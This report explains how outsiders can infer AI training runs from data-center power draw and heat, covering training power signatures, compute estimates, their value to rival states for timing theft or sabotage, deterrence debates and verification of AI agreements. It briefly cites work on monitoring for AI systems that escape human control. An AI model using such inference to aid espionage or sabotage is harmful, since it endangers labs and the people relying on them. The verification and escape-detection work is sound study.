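# Inferring AI training activity from data-center power, heat and cooling

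## How a training run becomes electricity demand and waste heat

A data center that trains a large AI model draws tens or hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and almost all of that energy leaves the building as heat. A grid company meters the supply, a satellite can photograph the cooling equipment, and an inspector could clamp a sensor around a cable. Outsiders may try to infer from such evidence whether a lab is training a model, when the training run began and how large it is. Foreign intelligence services have reason to want this information, and so do people who design international agreements on AI, because a limit on training needs a way to check that the parties comply.

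A training run is a continuous job, lasting days to months, that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) on many chips at once. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Both usually use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications in parallel. Electric current and heat are side channels, meaning physical by-products of computing that reveal something about the work. A signature is a pattern in a side channel that points to one kind of work. Training has a signature because of how engineers divide the job among chips.

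### One iteration

Training repeats a single cycle many thousands of times. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes this cycle. Each chip takes a small portion of the training data. In the forward pass, it computes the model's predictions for that portion. In the backward pass, it computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Each chip's gradients reflect only its own data, so the chips exchange gradients and sum or average them, an operation called all-reduce. Each copy of the model then receives the same update, and the next iteration begins.

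No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest one has finished the exchange. If some went ahead, their copies of the model would no longer match. Asynchronous methods tolerate this mismatch, but Choukse and colleagues note that they are less accurate and converge less reliably.

A chip's power draw depends mainly on how much arithmetic it is doing. During the forward and backward passes, its multiplication circuits run close to full load, and it draws nearly its thermal design power, the sustained maximum that its cooling must handle. That maximum is 700 watts for NVIDIA's H100, the chip this literature usually uses as a reference. While gradients travel over the network, the multiplication circuits are mostly inactive, and power falls towards the idle level. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new rack power supply, puts the drop at about 80% within milliseconds for an H100.

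The depth of the dip in a real run is less certain than that figure suggests. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) presents a statistical model of training power that other researchers have since reused. According to the parameters listed in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the model's average dip during training is only 30% of peak power. Software probably explains part of the difference, because the dip gets shallower as engineers overlap more of the communication with computation. However, Choukse and colleagues say that most such jobs keep a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration.

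A dip in one chip's power would be too small to notice in a building's load, but if *N* chips each swing by *p* watts at the same moment, the total swings by *N* × *p*. If they fluctuated independently, most of the swings would cancel and the total would grow only as √*N* × *p*, which for 10,000 chips is a hundred times smaller. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the synchronized case for 100,000 H100s. Each chip swings by 600 watts between full load and idle, or 667 watts at the grid after including power-supply losses, so the whole cluster swings by 66.7 MW. This assumes the deepest dip and perfect timing, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support for the proportional growth in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility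 Data Center Infrastructure*. They ran the same jobs on up to 16 servers and found that the standard deviation of power rose linearly with the number of servers.

### Inference, fine-tuning and idling

Inference uses the same chips for similar arithmetic, but the work is not synchronized. Kimpson and colleagues explain that serving software adds requests to a batch and removes them at every step, so the work per step keeps changing and no characteristic frequency emerges. Each request also starts with a short burst of heavy computation while the chip reads the prompt, and these bursts arrive at random. Because servers do not coordinate, their combined fluctuations grow in proportion to √*N*. The Uptime Institute (2026), a data-center advisory firm, also reports that inference does not produce the repeated facility-scale swings of training.

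Average power is a much poorer guide, because a busy inference hall can draw as much as a training hall. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a server with four H100s levelled off near 2.8 kW once requests came in fast enough, compared with a total rating of 3.52 kW for its processors. Inference demand does, however, vary over the day with user activity. When the same researchers simulated a 1 MW inference site using request patterns published by Microsoft, demand rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., though the daily curve flattened as the site approached full use.

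Fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model with a smaller set of data, goes through the same cycle of passes and exchanges as training. In Ko and Zhu's model, fine-tuning cycles more slowly, at 0.3–0.7 cycles a second compared with 0.5–1.5 for training, and its power dips much more deeply, by about 80% of peak. The frequency ranges overlap, so frequency alone cannot always distinguish a small fine-tuning job from the training of a new model, and the depth of the dips is more helpful.

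Idle chips still draw power. Vercellino and colleagues found that the processors in an idle server drew 420 watts, about 12% of their rated power. The share is higher when fans, memory and the server's other components are included.

### The signature by timescale

On a scale of seconds, the signature of a synchronized training run is its iteration cadence, the rate at which it alternates between heavy computation and communication. In published models, this cycle repeats about once a second, and Ko and Zhu cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. The cadence varies more widely in the production data of Choukse and colleagues, where the interval between power dips ranges from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the job's size, and most of the oscillation's energy lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The cadence can also vary within a single run,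 because one overheated chip or congested network link slows every other chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases in which such faults cut throughput by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Faster ripples, at 5 to 30 Hz, can occur during the high-power phase, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

Over minutes and hours, the whole job starts, stops and pauses. Operators regularly checkpoint the model, saving its state to storage so that they don't lose the entire run if something fails. The Uptime Institute reports that power drops steeply during a checkpoint and rises sharply again tens of seconds later. Failures are also common. Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or about one every 2.8 hours, and 419 of them were unplanned. A single faulty GPU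 could force the entire job to restart.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also brought the power swings to wide attention. When all the chips waited for a checkpoint or data exchange to finish, or when the job started or shut down, consumption across the data center could change at once by tens of megawatts. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale Risk of Power Grid Blackout*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts Meta's cluster at 24,000 H100s and 30 MW of computing capacity. If those figures are right, a swing of the size Meta described would have been a large part of the site's load.

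The slowest signals develop over weeks or months. A long run keeps the site's power draw high and fairly steady, except during the interruptions just described, and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) notes that one job can last for months. The sites themselves are also growing. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives a range of 300 MW to 10 GW for training campuses, with 2 GW facilities already partly in operation.

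### Measured power

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports early public measurements of one server with eight H100s and a manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. The server never drew more than about 8.4 kW, even in a stress test. It drew a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model and 1.86 kW while idle, so a hall of idle servers like this one would still draw nearly a quarter of its training load. Power also varied considerably with the workload. Training an image classifier drew a median of 4.7 kW with small batches and 6.3 kW with large ones. The researchers recorded one value a minute, far too slow to show a cadence.

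Vercellino and colleagues sampled power every tenth of a second. While training an image-generation model, the combined draw of sixteen four-GPU servers swung between about 12 and 48 kW, mostly during evaluation phases, when the job generated test images to measure training progress. Large swings can therefore have causes other than gradient exchange. These figures come from processor counters, which exclude fans, networking and power-supply losses, so they are not directly comparable with those of Latif and colleagues.

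There is still little open data on large training runs. The dataset *LLM-PowerTrace*, released in October 2026, covers fine-tuning and inference but leaves training across several servers and measurements of whole facilities to future work. For clusters of tens of thousands of chips, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish.

### From the substation to the chip

The fullest description of a working site is Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which traces how power flows through a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. At any such site, transformers step down the voltage from the utility's lines, and batteries and generators provide backup power during an outage. Meta's site then divides the power among 60 main switchboards of roughly 3 MW each, across five buildings. Each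 switchboard feeds smaller boards, which feed panels rated at up to 197.5 kW, and the panels feed the racks. A rack of 36 chips has a power budget of about 49 kW, and power supplies inside it convert the current for the chips.

Each stage removes some detail:

- Chips can exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds. Choukse and colleagues say that these peaks usually go no further than the rack's power supplies.
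- At the panels and switchboards, many racks add up. Ardestani and colleagues found that even synchronized chips peak a few milliseconds apart, which rounds off sharp edges but leaves a one-second cycle intact.
- The switchboards also carry cooling, storage and networking, which dilute the pattern.
- At the substation, buildings and jobs merge, and a small run can disappear behind a larger load.

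Unless batteries or filler computations smooth the load, the regular rise and fall in a large run's power draw reaches the grid. Whether a reading shows this cycle depends on the meter's averaging window. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of a cycle of frequency *f* by |sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|. For one cycle a second and a one-second window, the factor is zero, so the cycle doesn't appear in the record. Meta's rack power supplies average over one second. Choukse and colleagues say utilities compare planned with actual use over 5 to 15 minutes. At that resolution, a utility would see a run start and stop but not the cycles within it.

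### From the chip to the outside air

Computing stores almost none of the energy it uses, so the heat leaving a site closely matches the electricity entering it. The heat passes from the chip into air or a liquid, then usually through a heat exchanger into a loop of water. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, or cooling towers, which evaporate water, then pass the heat to the outside air. Latif and colleagues' server sat in a rack whose door was cooled by water supplied at 15.5 °C. At Meta's site, where the racks have no such water supply, liquid carries heat from the chips to neighboring cabinets, where fans transfer it to the hall's air.

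Brief changes in a training run's power are much harder to detect from heat than from electricity. Suppose that a site's cooling loop holds 1,000 cubic meters of water and that the chips' heat output falls by 100 MW for 0.3 seconds in each iteration. Each drop would cool the water by less than a hundredth of a degree. If the same drop lasted ten minutes because the run stopped, the water would cool by about 14 °C unless the cooling plant adjusted, so the plant has to respond. An observer can therefore use heat to infer when a run starts, when it stops for long periods and how large it is, but can infer little about the timing of its iterations.

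Cooling also makes it harder to infer computing load from a power meter. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total site power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Meta planned 2.7 MW for computing and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems on each switchboard, a ratio of 1.11 before upstream losses. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) puts cooling, storage and building operations at 10–30% of consumption in modern hyperscale sites, which would mean a PUE of 1.11 to 1.43. The upper end is somewhat too high, since storage normally counts as computing equipment. PUE also changes with the weather. Meta's cooling load rose in summer, at times above the planned level, so the same total reading can mean less computing in July than in January.

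### From megawatts to operations

A power reading gives a rough estimate of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

operations = (site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per chip) × peak speed × utilization × time

For example, a site that draws 150 MW at a PUE of 1.2 supplies 125 MW to its computing equipment. That is enough for about 89,000 H100-class chips at 1.4 kW each, including each chip's share of the server's power. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

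The 1.4 kW is a sound planning figure. Ardestani and colleagues' planning table fits 108,000 H100s into 150 MW, or 1.39 kW each, which appears to be power for the computing equipment alone. SemiAnalysis' numbers for the Llama 3 cluster work out to 1.25 kW. Actual draw can be lower. Latif and colleagues measured a median of 0.99 kW per chip, or about 1.15 kW after adding Meta's allowances for networking and supporting servers. The peak speed and the 40% are round numbers for illustration.

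| Changed assumption | Chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| None (the case above) | 89,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| PUE of 1.1 | 97,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| PUE of 1.4 | 77,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.15 kW per chip | 109,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% utilization | 89,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilization | 89,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days | 89,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips with twice the performance per watt | depends on the chip | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |

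The type of chip matters most here, and PUE, the quantity most specific to the building, matters least. A power meter does not show which chip is in use, yet Ardestani and colleagues found that the GB200 delivers about twice the H100's performance per watt. Even for a known chip, the amount of computation per unit of energy varies. In their projections, lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cut its power by 16.7% but its training performance by only 5%.

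The errors also multiply. For H100s and a run of known length, the estimate is 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations with a PUE of 1.4 and 30% utilization, but 4.6 × 10²⁶ with a PUE of 1.1, 1.15 kW per chip and 50% utilization. All these figures assume the whole site works on one run without interruption. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3, and interruptions at that rate would lower the estimate by up to a tenth. If half the chips were serving customers instead, the estimate would be twice the true figure.

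## What a rival state gains from knowing when and how large a lab trains

People disagree about how much it would harm a lab or its country if a foreign intelligence service learned, for example, that the lab had begun a training run in March that would finish in June and take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Some think the schedule and scale of training are worth protecting because a rival could use them to predict new models, time attacks and set policy. Others think companies and public records already disclose so much that little is left to hide.

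What a rival state gains depends partly on how precise its estimates are. Some decisions require dating a training run to within a week, while others require only a rough total of a country's training over a year.

### Five uses and the precision they need

The most obvious use is forecasting a rival's next model. A state that sees a 90-day run begin has three months' notice, plus however long the lab then spends on fine-tuning and testing. An error of a few weeks would do little harm to this forecast, and an error of a factor of two in scale would probably be tolerable. If a new model took ten times as much computation as the last one, an estimate between five and twenty times would still indicate a large increase. For the 150 MW site of H100s considered earlier, plausible estimates fell within a factor of about 1.6 of the middle value. That is accurate enough only if the observer also knows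 the type of chip, the length of the run and that the whole site is working on it.

The size of a training run is a weaker guide to what the model will be able to do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on AI deterrence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that even developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Techniques applied after the main training run can also improve a model considerably.

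A rival could also use the schedule to time a theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls a model's weights, or parameters, the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they embody its investment in data, algorithms and computing. The weights keep changing until training ends, so a thief who copies them early gets an unfinished model. Timing matters most when copying is slow or likely to be noticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, and a thief who started on the wrong version would lose that time.

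A state planning to steal the finished weights would need to know the end date only to within a week, and the scale of training would hardly matter. Even the date gives a limited advantage, because the lab keeps the weights for as long as it uses the model and the thief can take them at any point in that period. An intruder who can reach the weights can probably also read the training progress from the lab's own files. Outside evidence of timing is most useful to a state that has a recruited insider or dormant access to the lab's systems and wants to use it only once. It would also be more useful if labs stopped announcing their best models. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to derive more of their value from research inside the lab and less from sales, and a fall in power draw might then be one of the few outward signs that such a model was finished.

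Knowing how far a training run has progressed helps a saboteur little unless they can also destroy or corrupt its checkpoints, the saved versions of the model. As MIRI notes, developers can go back to the last good version. If an attack halts the chips an hour after a checkpoint, the lab loses an hour of training plus the time needed for repairs, whether this happens on day 5 or day 85. If the attacker also destroys or corrupts the checkpoints, an attack on day 85 could erase 85 days of work. A saboteur who could do that would want to know the schedule to within about a week.

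Many more saboteurs would benefit from knowing whether a site is training at all. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centers that train and serve military models could plausibly become targets, and compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Listing the sites requires only their locations, but choosing among them requires knowing what each site does. Power readings could also show a covert attacker whether the attack had worked. A load that dropped and stayed low for several days would be good evidence, but an hour's drop would not be, because faults often interrupt long runs.

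A rival may want to know whether a lab is ahead, has failed or has paused. Analysts can often compare countries by examining their models. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a US House committee, put China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights, so American analysts can test them directly. But a released model reflects work the lab finished some time ago, whereas a power reading reflects current activity. To detect a failure or a pause, an observer has to distinguish training from other work over a week or more and know roughly how long the run should have lasted. Even then, if the load falls after 60 days, the observer may not know whether the lab finished, gave up, paused or moved the job elsewhere. Labs announced pauses in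 2026 that a rival would have wanted to confirm independently.

Decisions about chip purchases and export controls need the least detail. A government deciding how many chips to buy, or which ones to withhold from a rival, wants to know the rival's total computing capacity to within perhaps a factor of two, over a year or longer. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese goal of 105 exaFLOPS of AI computing by 2025. That equals the peak speed of about 105,000 chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second each. An analyst can follow progress towards this goal by counting buildings and chips, without knowing when any training run took place. Training activity would be informative in one case, where a site known to contain only Chinese chips carried a large synchronized load for months. That would suggest the chips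 could replace restricted American ones.

Power and heat are attractive sources of this information because much of the other evidence stays inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that a training cluster's distinctive traffic travels over its internal network, where outsiders cannot see it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, lists training loads at frontier companies among the targets for intelligence-style monitoring. It also says that telemetry on energy flows provides signals that open-source methods cannot replicate.

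But a rival state does not have an inspector's access. Kimpson and colleagues imagine a verifier who installs and owns the power meter. A spy would have to plant a sensor, break into somebody's records or find a cooperative employee. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that power monitoring depends on help from the utility, which limits its use against an adversary.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

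Some strategists think rivals should be able to see each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a race to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to succeeding, because a state that had superintelligence alone might be able to dominate all the others. They argue that the prospect of sabotage can deter states from trying, and they call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage might begin with covert interference and escalate through cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers.

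A threat of sabotage works only if states can tell when to carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability would require each side to have sufficient visibility as well as the ability to sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja go further and treat visibility as a benefit to both sides. They want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable to each other, and they warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would invite panic. On their account, hiding a training run could make the country hiding it less safe, because a rival that cannot see what is happening may assume the worst. Information's value to a rival is therefore not enough to show that a lab should conceal it.

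The main objection is that states cannot observe the right things. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing capacity and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data can matter as much. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing program and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a powerful new architecture. His example of a surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than comparable American models and needed much less infrastructure. Even an accurate power reading would not have prevented the surprise, because it would have indicated a fairly modest project.

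Arnold has three further concerns:

- A breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond.
- Work spread over many labs and sites would stretch intelligence services, and the tools that might help with this do not exist yet.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, especially since an agency that watches a rival's progress may be able to steal its secrets too.

Others doubt that even fairly good intelligence could justify an attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will see each other's progress clearly and recognize the critical threshold in time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticized the proposal finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war.

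*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state that threatens to punish a violation must be able to detect it, and here the state would need the inspections to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt a policy of deterrence. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, that most projections leave months or years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence, and that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. The first point is fair as a comparison with an unregulated race, but it does not show that states can see enough for deterrence to work. The last point shows that a site is hard to hide, but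 not that a rival can tell what its chips are doing.

The value of a training signature for deterrence depends on which activity the threat is meant to prevent. MIRI quotes Hendrycks' example of a red line (an act that would trigger a response), which is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. These systems would mostly run inference and launch experiments of various sizes. Their combined load might not have the steady rhythm of one large training run, so an observer looking for that rhythm could miss them. MIRI would prefer a much earlier line, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centers. Rivals can see much of that from construction work and trade. Training signatures would be most useful for a rule that falls between these two lines, such as a limit on the size of a single training run.

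Other strategies would require less knowledge of the rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging AI-related conflict by making a country's AI industry more resilient. A state that expected to withstand an attack would have less reason to act on an uncertain estimate of its rival's progress.

### What security proposals for AI labs protect

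If training schedules were a serious intelligence leak, one might expect the strictest security proposals to list them as one. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a useful test because it sets out what a lab would need to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose work involves security staff from frontier labs. SL5 is the highest of the security levels that RAND proposed in 2024.

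The draft treats the power line as a channel an attacker could exploit. It requires radio shielding around the rooms that hold protected systems, and dedicated power conditioning to prevent "power-line analysis". Both measures fall under TEMPEST, a US government term for protection against signals that electronic equipment gives off unintentionally. But the draft's threat model does not include the size and dates of training runs among its critical assets, which are the most capable models, the research and software behind them, and their inputs and outputs.

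An attacker who wants to recover a cryptographic key from a power line needs to measure very fast fluctuations in power draw. Equipment that filters these out can leave the hourly average unchanged, so a lab could protect its secrets from power-line analysis and still reveal when a large run starts and stops.

Other security proposals also discuss these leaks mainly as a technical weakness to fix. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emanations among the ways to gain access to data or networks. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that governments fund research on hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, existing standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations.

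This does not mean that security specialists think schedules are harmless. They may believe that rivals already know them, or they may have prioritized protecting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that states have strong incentives to acquire advanced AI or to stop rivals from doing so, and they make the construction requirements depend on whether a lab fears sabotage as well as theft. A lab that feared sabotage would have more reason to protect its schedule.

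### What the public record already shows

One argument that little is left to hide is that outsiders can easily find data centers. In 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks data-center projects, reported that Amazon was planning a 7.65 GW gas-fired power plant in West Texas to supply a data-center campus. Cleanview took a few hours to identify the project and link it to Amazon, using tools it had spent more than two years building. Cleanview says Amazon then confirmed everything in its reporting.

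Trackers like this start with the permits that companies need for buildings and gas turbines, and with utilities' filings on the power they expect to deliver. Satellite images then show whether anyone has built what the documents describe, and can also expose false claims. Fermi America stated on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction at its Project Matador site, but Cleanview found in the images that none of the data-center buildings had begun to rise.

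Outside observers can learn a site's layout and equipment in considerable detail. At Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, Cleanview distinguishes five data-center buildings that opened between 2020 and 2023, newer ones designed for AI, and a group of tents powered by off-grid gas turbines. Companies also volunteer information. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the non-profit Epoch AI relied partly on Elon Musk's posts to conclude that 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips were running at xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

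Epoch AI now publishes estimates for 96 AI data centers with a combined computing capacity of 15.1 GW, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. It often gives the owner and chip type, and sometimes the AI company that uses the site. Private firms sell similar information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that SemiAnalysis sells its data-center model to companies for uses including forecasting and business intelligence. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a rival that follows these sources can see new capacity coming long before any model trains on it.

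Public sources also cover China, though it is a more closed society. The report by Strider and SCSP gave the addresses, operational status, computing capacity and main stakeholders of 207 Chinese AI data centers, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper said such information had usually been most useful to military and intelligence officials.

Rival states have access to commercial analysts of their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses data including satellite images and the position signals of ships and aircraft. It claims to have identified the refueling patterns of American aircraft-carrier groups and to have followed a US military build-up months in advance. The company does not disclose its sources or list its customers, so its claims deserve caution. Still, they suggest that open data can sometimes reveal activity as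 well as location. Activity is harder to detect at a data center than in a carrier group, because the building does not move and looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering requests.

Public sources also miss many sites. In November 2025, Epoch's database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. Data centers below 100 MW may each escape notice and still add up to a lot of computing power. The smallest would be hard to find by searching for unexplained electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so a steady load of that size is not enough to identify an AI site.

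The following table separates the facts that outsiders can usually establish for a large site from those they seldom can.

| Fact about a large site | Where outsiders find it | What it would help a rival do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Permits, satellite images | List possible targets |
| Power capacity | Utility filings, turbine permits, estimates from cooling equipment | Plan chip purchases and export policy |
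| Opening date | Successive satellite images, company statements | Predict when larger runs become possible |
| Type and number of chips | Company statements, estimates from power | Convert power into operations |
| Company using the site | Announcements, though some rental deals are secret | Attribute capacity to a lab |
| Start and end of a run | Occasional company statements | Time theft or sabotage, forecast a release |
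| Failures and pauses | Technical papers afterwards, company statements | Judge whether a lab is in trouble |
| Split between training and inference | Seldom available | Estimate the size of a run, choose a target |

An outsider cannot reliably estimate a run's size from a site's power without knowing how the site's computing is split between that run and other work. The largest site by power on Epoch AI's list is Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of computing capacity. Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, which would be about 620 to 830 MW here, and that companies may use the sites in its database for experiments, training or deployment. If an outsider knew only that one run took between 30% and 90% of the site's computing, its size would be uncertain by a factor of three, before any uncertainty about the chips,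 their efficiency or the length of the run.

Disclosure weakens some arguments for secrecy much more than others. A government planning export controls can get most of what it needs from published capacity figures, at least for the sites it knows about. A state that wants to time an attack or find out whether a run has failed still needs information that companies seldom publish during the run.

### What would settle the dispute

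Labs could test whether hiding power data would protect much by using training runs they have already finished. They know when each run started and stopped, how much computation it used and when it failed. A lab could ask one group of analysts to reconstruct these facts from the public record, and give a second group the site's power data as well, averaged over 15 minutes as a utility might record it. Hiding the power data would protect little if the first group could estimate the end of a run to within a week and its size to within a factor of two, but the data would be worth protecting if only the second group could. The test would need to include periods when the site was doing other work, because analysts would find the task too easy if they knew that every example contained a run.

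A rival state may be able to learn when a lab is training without measuring its power use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, notes that data centers depend on many people, including researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Any of them might know when a large job was running. Hacking could provide the same information, and Arnold, as well as Hendrycks and Khoja, describe security at most leading labs as remarkably or shockingly lax. If they are right, concealing power use at such a lab would make little difference, because a capable state could read the schedule directly. Concealment would become more valuable as the lab closed off those other routes. Past espionage cases, or exercises in which a security team tried to discover a lab's training schedule by any available means, would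 show whether those routes are still open at a given lab.

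## The case for using power and heat to verify an AI agreement

An arms-control inspector would often ask for the same facts that a lab might hide from a foreign spy. If two states agreed to limit AI training, each would want a verifier, an outside party that checks whether the other's data centers comply. How much the verifier can learn from power and heat depends on what the states have promised.

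| What the agreement requires | Physical evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared sites | Unexplained electricity demand, cooling equipment and heat in satellite images | Whether the building contains AI chips |
| Only permitted work at declared sites | The pattern of power draw over seconds to hours | What the work is for |
| Total computation below a limit | Energy used over the whole period | How many operations each unit of energy produced |
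| A pause | A lasting fall in power and heat | Which work stopped, if the site keeps running |

Power and heat are least useful for finding undeclared sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that satellite images can distinguish an AI data center from other data centers, or always from a factory, although the cooling equipment may help. They would rather track chips than buildings, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips and inspectors could follow the chips from there. They think searching for buildings might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, the computing equipment at a site with 50,000 chips would draw 70 MW.

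A complete shutdown is the easiest promise to check. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips cannot train anything without power. They say a verifier could confirm that the chips are off from the site's power draw, if it knew about any generators there, or perhaps from thermal images. They think states could do this within a year. But a shutdown also stops all permitted work at the site, so they see it as a measure for emergencies and transitions.

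### Why proponents want sensors outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips compute. Network taps could copy some of the data passing between chips. Analog sensors could measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

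Proponents of power sensors start from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Chips that report on themselves would give the most detail, but the verifier would have to trust hardware that the other state may have designed, built or tampered with. Designers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps avoid some of these problems, but the most thorough ones would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chips. Whistleblower programs need little new technology, but they fail if the few people who know about a violation stay loyal.

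A power meter requires much less from the data center's operator. Kimpson and colleagues argue that a verifier could clamp one around an input cable at an existing site and protect it from tampering, without trusting the operator's chips or staff. The operator's software can change how much power the chips draw, but it can't falsify the meter's readings. The meter also has no access to model weights or training data, which should make it easier for a state to accept.

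An operator could still try to bypass the meter with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the site for these and comparing the meter reading with the site's electrical equipment, cooling and heat output. Heat is useful because a hidden power supply adds to it. If a site gave off 100 MW of heat while its meters showed 60 MW, the verifier would know it had missed a supply.

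Both sides would still have to trust the sensor. The operator might fear that it contained a hidden listening device, and the verifier might fear that the operator had altered it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides approve a simple, open design, take apart randomly chosen devices, and keep the devices off the internet. Inspectors would read the records on site while the operator watched, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

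### Accounting for the chips

Baker and colleagues do not expect a verifier to look at a power curve and recognize a forbidden training run. They propose compute accounting, in which the operator declares all its large jobs and the verifier checks whether those jobs explain nearly all the computing that took place. They describe three ways to do this:

- The verifier counts the hours for which chips were active, which meters on the servers can show, and compares them with the hours that the declared jobs should have needed.
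- The verifier estimates the number of operations from the energy used and compares it with the number that the declared jobs required.
- The verifier checks whether the detailed pattern of power draw matches the pattern expected from each declared job.

The first method uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

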